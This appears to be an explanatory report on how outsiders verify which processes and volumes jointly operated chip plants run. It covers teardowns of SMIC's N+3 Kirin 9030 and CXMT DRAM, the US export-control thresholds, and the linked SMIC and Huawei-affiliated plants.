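# Verifying what jointly operated chip plants actually make

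## What a chip plant makes and why outsiders cannot see it

A chip plant makes integrated circuits, or chips, on thin discs of silicon. A large one costs billions of dollars, so companies often share the cost. Two firms may own a plant together, or one may own it while another supplies the manufacturing process, the machines or most of the orders. Outsiders may need to know what such a plant makes. A government that subsidized it wants the chips it paid for, and a buyer may have to rule out parts from a particular factory. The question has become most pressing in American export control. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of machines, software and services to plants in China based on how advanced the plants' chips are. A company that admits to making advanced chips there can lose its suppliers, so it has a reason to say it makes older, simpler ones.

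### From wafer to finished chip

A chip starts as a design file, which may come from a company without a factory, such as Nvidia or HiSilicon, the design arm of the Chinese technology group Huawei. These companies hire a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs. Taiwan's TSMC is the largest foundry, and SMIC, based in Shanghai, is the largest in China. Samsung and Intel both design and make chips.

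Production begins with a wafer, a silicon disc usually 300 mm across. One machine deposits a thin film on it and another coats the film with a light-sensitive resist. A lithography machine then projects light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. Developing the resist uncovers part of the film, and an etching machine removes the uncovered part. Other machines implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, polish the surface and measure the result. The cycle repeats for dozens of layers, and the whole process commonly takes two or three months.

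The finished wafer holds many copies of the same circuit, each called a die once it is cut out. A packaging firm usually does the cutting, then connects the die to its outside contacts, encloses it and tests it. For most AI processors, the packager also mounts high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory dies, beside the processor. The plant's product is therefore a processed wafer, which may go to another company in another country. The finished package usually carries the designer's name and seldom the plant's. US export rules also treat fabrication and packaging as separate businesses. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defines a "front-end fabricator" by its work on the surface of the wafer and puts assembly, packaging and testing companies in a different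 category.

Yield is the share of dies that work, and it falls steeply as dies get larger, because one speck or misprint can ruin a whole die. A common approximation puts yield at e^(−D×A), where D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Suppose D is 0.2. A 300 mm wafer has room for roughly 640 dies of 1 cm², about the size of a phone processor, and 82% of them, or 525, would work. The same wafer has room for about 90 dies of 6 cm², the size of a large AI processor, and 30% of them, or 27, would work. So 10,000 wafers a month could mean about five million phone processors or 270,000 AI processors. An outsider who knows the number of wafers still needs the die size and the defect rate to estimate the number of working chips, and companies guard the defect rate closely.

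### Node names, and why a list of machines does not settle the process

The industry labels each generation of manufacturing process, or process node, in nanometres, such as 28 nm, 14 nm or 7 nm. A smaller number means a denser chip. Engineers call this shrinking "scaling", which the VLSI Symposium's glossary, *VLSI 2016 Tipsheet technical terms* (2016), defines as making transistors and other circuit elements smaller so that more fit on a chip. The numbers once corresponded to a length on the silicon, but they no longer do. In TSMC's 7 nm process, for example, the finest wires repeat about every 40 nm. Companies also choose their own labels, so one firm's 10 nm can be about as dense as another's 7 nm.

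Transistors made with older processes lie flat, or "planar". At 16 or 14 nm, most foundries switched to a design in which current runs through an upright fin with the gate wrapped around three sides. A laboratory can see the fins in a cross-section of the chip, so it can tell the two designs apart whatever the maker calls its process.

Lithography machines are the obvious clue to a plant's level, and for the nodes most in dispute they are an ambiguous one. An immersion machine projects light with a wavelength of 193 nm through a layer of water, which sharpens the image. The finest half-pitch it can print, meaning half the distance from one line to the next, is

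k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture,

where the numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can handle and k stands for the difficulty of the process. US rules set k at 0.25, the physical limit for a single exposure. With the best immersion lenses, whose numerical aperture is 1.35, the sum comes to about 36 nm, or one line every 72 nm. The tightest wires in a typical 28 nm process repeat about every 90 nm, so one exposure prints them. Wires 40 nm apart are out of reach.

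Plants get round the limit by repeated patterning. One method is to print and etch a set of lines 80 nm apart, then print a second set in the gaps, which leaves a line every 40 nm. Another is to print one set, coat the sides of each line with a film and dissolve the original lines, leaving two thin walls where each line stood. Doing this twice turns one line into four, which is how plants make fins about 30 nm apart. TSMC made its first generation of 7 nm chips, from 2018, using only immersion machines, before it brought in newer extreme ultraviolet machines, which use a much shorter wavelength. SMIC later made Huawei's 7 nm phone chip with immersion machines too.

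Each extra exposure in repeated patterning takes machine time, so the plant finishes fewer wafers. Each extra pattern also has to land within a nanometre or two of the last one, or yield falls sharply. Engineers call this alignment error overlay, and the US rules use it to distinguish otherwise similar immersion machines. In the January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security put machines with a resolution of 45 nm or finer under one entry of its control list if their overlay is 1.50 nm or less, and under another if it is between 1.50 and 2.40 nm. The list also covers design software for repeated patterning and certain measuring equipment with software for non-planar transistors.

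A complete inventory of a plant's equipment would show what it could make. The mix of etching, deposition and measuring tools around the lithography machines narrows the possibilities, but a plant can run 28 nm and 7 nm wafers through the same immersion machines in the same week. Even a visitor on the factory floor would struggle to tell them apart, because the wafers travel in closed carriers and are processed behind panels.

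Inventories also go out of date. One commenter on the October 2022 controls told the US government that some Chinese foundries may resell part or all of a production line to makers of military products. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) accepted that transfers inside China were a concern. It cited existing licence requirements, Chinese import certificates and the toolmakers' staff, who typically work on site to help operate the machines. Those staff are probably the best-placed outsiders in any plant, but their employers earn money from the customer they would be reporting on.

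### Forms of joint operation and five separate claims

When companies share a plant, outsiders need to know who owns, runs and directs it, as well as which process it uses. In a joint venture, the partners hold shares in the company that owns a plant or its equipment. The buildings, equipment and output can each be divided differently. Where Kioxia and Sandisk make flash memory together in Japan, for example, Kioxia owns and runs the buildings, ventures belonging to both companies hold much of the equipment, and each partner takes about half of the wafers. A technology partnership needs no shared equity. IBM, for example, supplies process technology to Rapidus, a Japanese company that owns its own plant. A company can also run a plant largely for one customer, who may steer it through orders, advance payments or seconded engineers without being a shareholder. Legally separate plants can also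 stand on one site and share power, staff or stocks of wafers.

A chip plant's customers can be hard to distinguish from its partners. US rules on chip subsidies restrict "joint research" with certain foreign organisations. According to the text on CustomsMobile, a site that reposts US regulations, the term includes research done within a joint venture but excludes engineering work on the manufacturing process for an existing product when the only purpose is to let a customer use a foundry or packaging service. Two groups of visiting engineers could work at the same desks, one doing joint research and the other doing excluded customer work, and the plant's share register would not show the difference.

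A statement about a joint plant usually combines claims about who controls it, which process it runs, how much it makes, for whom, and where the output goes. Each of these five claims needs its own evidence. A 7 nm chip examined in a laboratory proves that some plant ran a 7 nm process, but not whether that plant made a thousand wafers or a hundred thousand. A share register may show who owns a plant, but the plant's entire output may belong to someone else.

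Even the plant's own managers may not know who the chips are for or where they will go. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave several reasons for this in January 2025. A foundry's contract may forbid it to analyse the customer's design file, and judging a chip's performance from the file is difficult anyway. The customer may misstate what the chip can do, or order a die that looks harmless and have a packaging firm combine it with others into a much more powerful product. The agency concluded that controls should rest on facts a manufacturer can verify: the node, which a foundry knows at once, and the number of transistors, which the foundry and packager can work out together.

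Foundries and packagers must presume that a logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below is a restricted data-centre chip unless approved evidence shows otherwise. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, gave designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips fewer ways to rebut that presumption. TSMC then reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers (Morales, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, 2026).

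Investigators outside the plant have seven main kinds of evidence to work with.

| Evidence | What investigators do with it | Claims it bears on most |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Open a finished chip and measure its structure (a teardown) | Process, sometimes the maker |
| Buildings | Compare satellite and ground photographs over time | Size, links between sites |
| Tools | Trace orders, deliveries and servicing of machines | Possible processes, upper limit on output |
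| Company records | Read share registers, accounts and tenders | Control, sometimes customers |
| Trade data | Follow machines and materials in, and chips out | Volume, destination |
| Insiders | Question staff, suppliers and former employees | Any of the five, usually without names |
| Inspectors | Examine machines and files on site, if the company and its government admit them | Process, use of particular machines |

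### The legal line between older and advanced chips

In export control the claim about process carries the most weight, because US law attaches consequences to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security made "advanced-node integrated circuits" a defined term in October 2023 and revised the definition in January 2025. A chip falls within it on any of these grounds:

| Type of chip | Threshold |
|---|---|
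| Logic (processors and similar) | Non-planar transistors, or a production node of 16/14 nm or less |
| NAND (flash storage) | 128 layers or more |
| DRAM (working memory) | A memory cell smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres, or more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die |

Makers of high-bandwidth memory join the stacked dies with through-silicon vias, which are vertical connections through a die. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists no changes to these thresholds in the November 2026 rule.

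The test for logic chips has two parts, the node and the shape of the transistor, because company labels are unreliable. The definition of the node refers to a figure in the 2016 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, an industry forecast. The shape of the transistor settles cases where the label would mislead. Intel first used fin-shaped transistors in a process it called 22 nm, so chips from that process count as advanced despite the number.

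The DRAM test shows how easily officials can set such a threshold in the wrong place. In October 2022 they set it at a half-pitch of 18 nm. In December 2024 they replaced that label with the physical values the Roadmap gave for it, a cell of 0.0019 square micrometres and a density of 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. Weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security revised both figures, after finding that the Roadmap described a theoretical model and that the 18 nm memory actually in production was less dense. A 16-gigabit die had to be smaller than about 56 mm² to exceed the December density limit, but since January 2025 any such die smaller than 80 mm² exceeds the limit. The agency acknowledged that the change brought in DRAM plants that the December definition had left out.

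Other US rules use different cutoffs. The subsidy regulations in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, describe older logic chips as those of the 28 nm generation or earlier. A planar 22 nm chip is newer than that but not new enough to count as an advanced-node chip.

### How US controls reach a plant abroad

The best-known instrument is the Entity List, a list of organisations that US officials consider a risk to national security or foreign policy. Nobody may send them controlled goods without a licence. In December 2024 the Commerce Department added 140 entities in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, as Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) reports, and involvement in making advanced-node chips was among the grounds. Because the list identifies organisations by name, it suits a company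 with one plant better than a site where several companies share buildings and a new one can register at any time.

The Commerce Department can send a company an "is-informed" letter saying that certain sales now need a licence, which is quicker and less public than amending the published rules. Under the January 2025 rule, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security can also use these notices for foreign-made goods. An official may give the notice orally but must confirm it in writing within two working days. A company that has not received a letter is still bound by the general rules.

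Many of these goods never enter the United States. The foreign direct product rule brings them under US law if they are the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if they come from a plant whose main equipment is such a product. The rule is further limited to certain goods and certain recipients or destinations. South Korean companies, for example, make most high-bandwidth memory. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that when US officials added this memory to the control list in December 2024, stacks made outside the United States became subject to US licensing if they met the rule's conditions.

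*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), issued the same month by the Bureau of Industry and Security, created versions of the rule aimed at advanced-node production itself. One applied to chipmaking equipment bound for 16 specially marked organisations on the Entity List. In January 2025 the agency extended it to any company, listed or not, located at a facility that produces advanced-node logic or DRAM in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The extension applies only if the seller has "knowledge" of that production, which in US export law includes awareness of a high probability that it is happening. A toolmaker with a customer on a shared site therefore also has to find out what the other companies there make.

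## SMIC and Huawei: identifying the process by taking chips apart

SMIC discloses little about its most advanced processes. Most of what outsiders know comes from laboratories that bought products containing SMIC's chips, cut the chips open and measured them. Without the company's help, a teardown is probably the best available evidence of which process a plant runs.

### From a mining chip to a flagship phone

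In the early 2020s SMIC described 14 nm as its core capability, though it told investors in 2020 that it was working with clients on something more advanced. In July 2022 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart for paying clients, wrote that SMIC was shipping a 7 nm chip for mining bitcoin. The Taipei Times reported that the customer was the Chinese company MinerVa Semiconductor. MinerVa had already shown a 7 nm chip on its website and dated the chip's mass production to July 2021, but didn't name the manufacturer.

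The difference between 14 nm and 7 nm mattered legally because the United States had, since late 2020, restricted sales to SMIC of equipment for 10 nm chips and below. But the finding did not prove that anyone had broken the law, because the licensing policy presumed denial only for items "uniquely required" at 10 nm and below. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a 2023 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that this covered little equipment. Industry sources told CSIS that plants can sometimes reuse more than 90% of their equipment between 14 nm and 10 nm processes. Apart from extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, SMIC could legally buy nearly everything it needed.

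SMIC calls its 7 nm-class processes N+1, N+2 and N+3. The mining chip came from N+1. Mining chips are fairly easy to make because they lack the dense blocks of SRAM (fast on-chip memory) that a phone chip needs. The Kirin 9000S was therefore a bigger step. Huawei launched this processor, which included a 5G modem, in the Mate 60 Pro in August 2023. TechInsights took one of the phones apart for Bloomberg News and traced the processor to N+2. TSMC had made Huawei's previous flagship chip on a 5 nm process, but Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020.

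Two more Kirin processors made on N+2 followed. When the Mate 80 appeared in late 2025, Huawei gave few technical details about its Kirin 9030, and observers guessed that the chip was made on a 5 nm, 6 nm or improved N+2 process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process as N+3, a denser version of N+2 that was still well short of the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Six months later, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) gave far more detailed measurements from a second laboratory, in the first public teardown from the research firm SemiAnalysis's lab in Oregon.

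### How a laboratory takes a chip apart

The laboratory first buys the product, usually from a shop. TechInsights' *CXMT CXDQ3A8AM-CG 2x nm 8 Gb DDR4 SDRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis*, for example, covers an early die from CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, that analysts extracted from an ordinary memory module. Buying more than one version of a product helps because their parts can differ. The Oregon laboratory obtained both the Mate 80 Pro and the Pro Max and found different memory in them.

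X-ray tomography, which builds a three-dimensional picture from many X-ray images, can show the dies before the package is opened. In the Mate 80, the memory sits above the processor with a thin wiring layer between them, so technicians must remove the memory to expose the processor.

The Oregon team used markings to identify the exact Samsung memory part in one phone, and found a package in another marked with a CXMT code and a packaging date in week 45 of 2025. Processor dies rarely carry the foundry's name, so analysts have to identify the foundry from the die's structure.

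Photographs of the bare die give the first clues about the process. The Kirin 9030 covers about 140 mm², almost the same as its predecessor, the Kirin 9020, but holds more circuitry. Its mid-sized processor cores have nearly the same design as the 9020's but are about 22% smaller, and a 128-kibibyte block of cache memory shrank from 0.0477 to 0.0392 mm². Engineers can save some area by rearranging a circuit, but shrinkage like this across the die suggests a new process.

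To measure the process, technicians cut slices thin enough for an electron beam to pass through and photograph them in a transmission electron microscope. One cut crosses the transistors' fins and shows every second layer of wiring. Another, at right angles, shows the gates and the remaining layers. Cutting in the right spot is difficult. One of the Oregon cuts, meant for the graphics processor, showed rows of three and five fins that did not fit ordinary logic. Chemical analysis showed that the cut had gone through a neighboring memory block.

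From these images analysts take four main kinds of measurement:

- **Fin pitch**, the distance from one fin to the next.
- **Gate pitch**, the same distance for the gates that switch the transistors.
- **Metal pitch**, the distance between neighbouring wires, taken separately for each layer.
- **Cell height**, the height of the rows in which designers place standard circuits such as logic gates.

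The last step is to match the numbers to a known process. SMIC had not published a description of N+3, so Ahmad and Wagner compared the Kirin with N+2 and with a cheap phone processor, the MediaTek Helio G99, which TSMC makes on its N6 process. The table gives their main results. Some of the N+2 and N6 figures are derived from percentage differences they report, and the N+2 density is calculated from its gate pitch and cell height.

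| Dimension | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Metal pitch, lowest layer (M0) | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 40 nm |
| Metal pitch, M1 | 42 nm | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| Metal pitch, M2 | 42 nm | 40 nm | 40 nm |
| Metal pitch, M3 | 44 nm | 44 nm | 40 nm |
| Million transistors per mm² | about 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

The identification rests on several measurements taken together. N+3 has the same M3 pitch as N+2, and its two thickest wiring layers, at 1,920 and 4,600 nm, are also unchanged. Both SMIC processes fit three M1 wires into the space of two gates, while TSMC's N6 has one wire per gate. N+3 therefore looks like a revision of N+2 rather than a TSMC process. This is worth checking because dies made by TSMC have turned up inside Huawei's AI processors.

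### Why the smallest pitch misleads

The 32.5 nm figure attracted the most attention because the equivalent wires in Panther Lake, Intel's latest laptop processor, are 36 nm apart. Intel makes Panther Lake on 18A, a process several generations ahead of anything SMIC has. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* put the comparison in its headline. Ahmad and Wagner did too, but then called it cherry-picked.

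M0 is the lowest layer of wiring and runs short distances inside a single cell. The 18A process can make these wires at a 32 nm pitch, but Intel chose a looser pitch for Panther Lake. The process uses a more advanced design that delivers power through the back of the wafer, so the front doesn't have to hold the power lines and the signal wires can spread out.

The usual measure of transistor density is a weighted average for two standard circuits, a simple logic gate called a NAND gate (60%) and a storage circuit called a flip-flop (40%). It does not include metal pitch. The NAND gate has four transistors and is normally three gate pitches wide. On N+3 it covers 171 × 228 nm, or about 0.039 square micrometres, which gives 103 million transistors per mm². On N6 it covers 171 × 240 nm, which gives 97 million. SMIC's lead of about 5% comes entirely from its shorter cell. Its M0 wires are also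 19% closer together, and tight wiring helps engineers shrink a cell, but the measure counts only the cell's final size. By this measure, 18A with its densest cells holds about 60% more transistors per mm² than N+3.

SMIC had to work hard to reach such a fine pitch. Double patterning on an immersion machine gets the pitch down to about 36 nm, so 32.5 nm takes quadruple patterning. The wires also alternate between widths of about 21.5 and 24 nm, the kind of variation that repeated patterning leaves. TSMC's N6 needs no more than double patterning for the layers the Oregon team measured.

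The cuts cannot show what kind of light printed the pattern. Ahmad and Wagner say that they can tell double from quadruple patterning, but they do not assign any layer to extreme ultraviolet. The common claim that SMIC did not use extreme ultraviolet machines therefore depends partly on Dutch export controls, which have barred ASML, the only supplier, from selling them to China. TechInsights' later *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, available to subscribers, reconstructs the full set of masks and the patterning technology for each layer.

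The Oregon team took only a handful of cuts and treats the smallest dimensions it measured as approximate. The TSMC chip gives a rough idea of the error, because engineers already know the dimensions of that process well. Its fins measured 34 nm apart, against a usual figure of 33 nm. Its M2 wires measured about 43 nm apart, against 40 nm, perhaps because the wires were sparse where the team cut. An error of that size would not change the identification of the Kirin's process, though it could make two similar processes harder to tell apart.

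The Kirin 9030 legally counts as an advanced-node chip simply because its transistors have fins, whether people call the N+3 process 5, 6 or 7 nm.

### CXMT: the same process on both sides of the line

DRAM has no such clear marker. CXMT called one of its processes 17 nm, which placed it under the original US export controls on half-pitches of 18 nm or less. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese DRAM maker CXMT 18.5nm node allegedly complies with U.S. export rules*, which cites the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes, the company then told US authorities that the process was not a true 17 nm and was closer to 18.5 nm. CXMT had good reason to say so, because its first plant in Hefei was nearly full at about 100,000 wafers a month and it needed foreign machines to add another 40,000.

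Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) describe a second step in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*. They write that the 2023 US rules changed how half-pitch is calculated, which put CXMT's unchanged process just outside the controls, and that the company renamed the process 19 nm. They also note that Applied Materials, an American toolmaker that lobbied on the rules, had earned more than $3 billion from CXMT, but they show no link between the two. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, argues for tighter controls, so their account of the formula deserves some caution until someone else confirms it.

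The arithmetic of a memory cell shows how such a thing could happen. A modern DRAM cell ideally covers an area of 6F², where F is the half-pitch. At 18 nm that is 6 × 18², or 1,944 square nanometres. This is the cell area in the Bureau of Industry and Security's December 2024 definition. Real cells are larger than the ideal. TechInsights rated CXMT's first DDR4 die at 22 nm, which would give an ideal cell of 0.0029 square micrometres, but the actual cell covered 0.0045. Anyone who worked backwards from that area would get a half-pitch of about 27 nm. Both numbers describe the same die, and neither involves a false measurement. (This is an illustration. The 2023 formula may have worked differently.)

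The later definitions use cell area and density, which a laboratory can measure without choosing a label, but the density limit fell from 0.288 gigabits per mm² in December 2024 to 0.20 in January 2025. Electronics360's *Chinese memory vendors catching up quickly* (2025) describes a 16-gigabit CXMT die that covers 66.99 mm², or 0.239 gigabits per mm². On density alone, the same die was uncontrolled under the December limit and controlled about six weeks later. It could still have counted as advanced in December if its cells were small enough, since a chip needs to meet only one of the tests.

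Density also depends on the product. The CXMT memory in the Mate 80 Pro Max appears to come from the company's fourth-generation process, G4, for which Ahmad and Wagner give a density of about 0.3 gigabits per mm². TechInsights' *CXMT G4 16Gb DDR5 DRAM Process Analysis* also assigns a 16-gigabit CXMT die for computers to G4. If that is the die with a density of 0.239, the same process produced chips above and below the December limit.

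TrendForce's *CXMT’s Rapid Expansions Impacted by US Export Controls* (2025) reported that the January rule covered all of CXMT's processes, including the older G3, which was already in mass production. American equipment suppliers began to withdraw their staff from CXMT's plants in mid-February. A teardown could have established the size of CXMT's cells at any point, but determining whether they were restricted would also have required the definition in force that month. Still, a record of cell areas remains useful when officials change the limit, unlike a record that reads "18.5 nm".

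### Who pays, and who checks

TechInsights sells subscriptions to its reports. It says the people who need them include chip designers, process engineers and competitive intelligence teams, and that they can be used to plan equipment purchases. Private equity firms own much of the company. SemiAnalysis sells custom teardowns, mostly of data-centre hardware, and published much of the Kirin study free to advertise its new laboratory. It competes directly with TechInsights, which it says is up for sale and has invested too little in equipment.

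Both companies gain from a striking result, and outsiders cannot check everything they sell. TechInsights keeps its density figures for N+3 behind a subscription. Its public wording has also changed. It called N+3 significantly less scaled than commercial 5 nm, but a week later its *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described the process as "approaching 5nm-class technology". Both descriptions can be true, but they give rather different impressions of SMIC's progress.

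The stronger check is that two rival laboratories, TechInsights and SemiAnalysis, examined the Kirin 9030 and both identified N+3. SemiAnalysis would have had good reason to publicise a mistake by TechInsights. In 2022 an unnamed person familiar with SMIC's work also confirmed the mining-chip finding, and MinerVa's website gave the production date. Speed and power tests of the Kirin 9030 are consistent with a process some generations behind the best, since the chip performs roughly like those in high-end Android phones from three years earlier.

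Uanalyze (2025), a Taiwanese financial outlet, reports that the Chinese government put TechInsights on its "unreliable entity list" in October 2025. The list allows officials to restrict a foreign organisation's dealings in China. The listing did not prevent the Mate 80 teardown two months later.

### What the silicon leaves open

A laboratory can only take apart a chip that it can buy. CXMT has told an engineering conference about an experimental DRAM with an 18 nm half-pitch, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's memory maker CXMT reportedly violates U.S. export rules*, but outsiders cannot measure it until it goes into a product. Phones are easy to obtain, but processors that go straight from a packaging firm into a Chinese data centre are much harder to get.

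Teardowns also identify a process late. If MinerVa's date is right, SMIC had been making 7 nm mining chips for a year before TechInsights identified one. Patel and colleagues wrote in October 2024 that SMIC was already using N+3 for Huawei's AI chips, and public physical proof of the process came 14 months later. Laboratory work accounts for little of that delay, since TechInsights identified the Kirin 9030 within weeks of the phone's launch. Before a launch, however, a process has already gone through development, early production and the build-up of stock. If a regulator waits for a teardown before acting on machine sales, the machines will usually have been delivered already.

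A teardown can't measure yield, because every processor in a working phone has passed its tests. A die from a plant where 20% of dies work can look the same as one from a plant where 90% do. Analysts estimate yield from other evidence. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, suspect that CXMT's yields on G4 are below the industry's usual 85–90%, partly because its profit margins were low in 2024 and 2025. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicts low yields for large AI chips on N+3, since the process is new and the dies are much bigger than a phone processor. That prediction is reasonable, but the teardown did not measure yield.

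The same goes for volume. CSIS said in 2023 that about half of Huawei's expected 40 million phones that year would use the new 7 nm chip, but the number came from sales projections.

Finally, a cross-section seldom shows which plant made a chip. Two plants with the same recipe and similar machines make nearly identical structures, and a laboratory would need known samples from each to look for small differences. SMIC has several plants, some connected so closely that wafers can pass between the buildings. Identifying the company may also become harder. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, another Shanghai foundry group, at the Chinese government's direction. If both companies put N+3 into production, a chip that matches it could have come from either one.

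## Linked and neighbouring plants of SMIC and Huawei's partners

US officials can refuse a machine for one SMIC building and approve the same machine for the building next door. That makes sense only if the two buildings work separately, which outsiders can rarely check. A similar problem has come up in Shenzhen, where several young companies with reported ties to Huawei have built plants close to one another or to plants under US restrictions.

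### The track between two SMIC buildings

In October 2024 Patel and colleagues described a "wafer bridge", an overhead track that automatically moves wafers between two SMIC plants. They argued that, for production purposes, the buildings form one plant with a continuous cleanroom. US rules still treated them as two. The one working on advanced logic for AI chips was tightly restricted, while the other could import most foreign tools because it ran older processes.

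Michael McCaul (2024), then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, identified the restricted side a week later as SMIC South, formally Semiconductor Manufacturing South China Corporation. This Shanghai company is itself a joint venture. After a 2020 funding round, SMIC held about 38.5% of the shares, and national and Shanghai state investment funds held the rest. In his testimony to Congress, *Protecting the Foundation*, Chris McGuire (2025) describes SMIC South as China's most advanced chip plant, with the country's largest 7 nm line. McGuire worked on US technology controls at the White House and now argues for stricter ones.

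The identity of the other building is less certain. Tom's Hardware reports in *US lawmakers fire back at government's chip sanctions against China* that the bridge joins SN1, the leading-edge plant, to Fab 1, an older plant of SMIC's Shanghai subsidiary. Its source is a congressional letter that names neither building. The claim is also doubtful because Fab 1 processes 200 mm wafers, whereas advanced plants use 300 mm wafers. A production machine is normally set up for one size, so the two plants could not usefully exchange half-finished wafers. Either the track leads somewhere else, or it matters much less than Patel and colleagues suppose.

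The legal difference between the plants was also smaller than "restricted" and "free" suggest. SMIC and its main subsidiaries had been on the Entity List since December 2020, so American suppliers needed a licence to export to any of them. The difference lay in how officials treated the applications. McCaul complained that they presumed denial only for SMIC South and were lenient with the rest of the group. He cited data his committee had released in 2021, which showed that officials approved $40 billion of exports to SMIC over six months and denied fewer than 1% of the applications.

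A photograph of a structure joining two buildings doesn't show what moves inside it. To argue that the plants are sharing, Patel and colleagues ask readers whether they believe that nothing crosses. McCaul went further and called SMIC South's 7 nm chips a "smoking gun", because the plant would have lacked the necessary American tools if everyone had obeyed the licences. His conclusion doesn't follow, because SMIC South could have made the chips using old stock and help from companies in allied countries, without any wafers crossing the bridge. In the same letter, he wrote that officials had probably approved enough licences for SMIC to stockpile what it needed. McGuire adds that Dutch and Japanese companies kept supplying and servicing machines at SMIC South, which their own governments largely allowed.

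Still, the automated track probably carries wafers at least some of the time, since a company would have little reason to build one otherwise. Finding out whether those wafers hold advanced chips would require the plants' production records, the machines' logs or an account from someone who works there, and neither Patel and colleagues nor McCaul provides any of these.

### How the December 2024 rules treat linked buildings

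The Bureau of Industry and Security addressed part of the problem a month later, in its December 2024 rule. The rule treats each building as a separate "facility", but a physical connection that allows production across several buildings is a red flag, a warning sign the seller must resolve before going ahead. If one of the connected buildings makes advanced-node chips, the seller must presume that the others do too. The controls on advanced plants then apply to all of them, unless the seller can show that the building receiving the machine takes no part in making them. To show this, the seller should ask the Bureau for an advisory opinion.

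Two days after the rule took effect, Representative John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), wrote to the Commerce Secretary that the rule had created a new loophole for plants connected by a bridge or tunnel. That is hard to reconcile with the text, which treats connected buildings as one plant by default. His request for stronger safeguards at plants that are merely near each other has a better basis, because the red flag depends on a physical connection and a street between two plants is enough to avoid it. A seller trying to rebut the presumption will also rely heavily on what the customer says about its own production.

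Moolenaar's broader objection was that officials, already struggling with a company-by-company list, had now moved to a plant-by-plant one. The companion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), shows what he meant:

| Company | How officials treat licence applications |
|---|---|
| SMIC South and two SMIC companies in Beijing | Presumption of denial |
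| SMIC itself | Presumption of denial, but case-by-case review for items used to make 200 mm wafers at a 200 mm plant |
| Seven other SMIC entries, including Shenzhen and Tianjin | Presumption of denial, with case-by-case review in some circumstances |
| Si'En Qingdao | Presumption of denial |
| SwaySure and Pengxinxu | Presumption of denial for the more sensitive tools, case-by-case review for the rest |
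| Wuhan Xinxin | General standards for advanced-node plants, plus a licence exception for some older equipment |

The exception in the last row, Restricted Fabrication Facility (RFF), lets a listed plant that does not currently make advanced-node chips buy certain older equipment without a licence for each shipment. Only Wuhan Xinxin qualified, so the exception was unrelated to the differences among SMIC's plants, although Moolenaar discussed the two together.

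In return, the seller must give the Bureau of Industry and Security 45 days' notice of each shipment, with the customer's address, the price and the expected date. It must report the installation of chipmaking equipment within 30 days and confirm once a year that nobody is using the equipment for advanced-node chips. If it learns that the use has changed, it must report this within one business day. The Bureau expected 306 advance notices, 306 installation reports and 102 annual confirmations a year. It expected few or no reports of changed use, provided that companies kept to the other terms.

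These reports would show officials where a machine went and when. The reports are weaker evidence of what the machine makes, because the seller has to learn that from the customer or from its own engineers on site.

### The plants reported to belong to Huawei's network

In 2024 Patel and colleagues described a network of chip plants, toolmakers and material suppliers that they said Huawei controlled with the support of the Chinese state. They pointed out that only some of these companies were on the Entity List, and that some of the others were neighbours of companies on it. Pengjin, a gallium nitride start-up (the material is used in power and radio chips), was building across the street from PXW, an advanced logic chipmaker that was on the list. Pensun, which was not on the list at the time, had a new plant next to SMIC's in Shenzhen.

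| Company | What it reportedly makes | Reported tie to Huawei | Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|
| PXW (Pengxinwei) | Logic chips on contract | Analysts and press place it in the network | Already listed; controls tightened in December 2024 |
| Pensun (Pengxinxu) | Chips on contract | US finding that it may contribute to Huawei's chip efforts | Added December 2024 |
| SwaySure | DRAM | The same US finding; a site beside Huawei's in a matching style | Added December 2024 |
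| SiCarrier | Chipmaking machines | The same US finding; origin in a Huawei laboratory | Added December 2024 |
| Pengjin | Gallium nitride chips | McGuire calls it a Huawei affiliate; site opposite PXW | Unlisted in November 2025 |
| Fujian Jinhua | DRAM | Some accounts place it in the network; the December rule mentions no tie | Listed in 2018; controls tightened in December 2024 |

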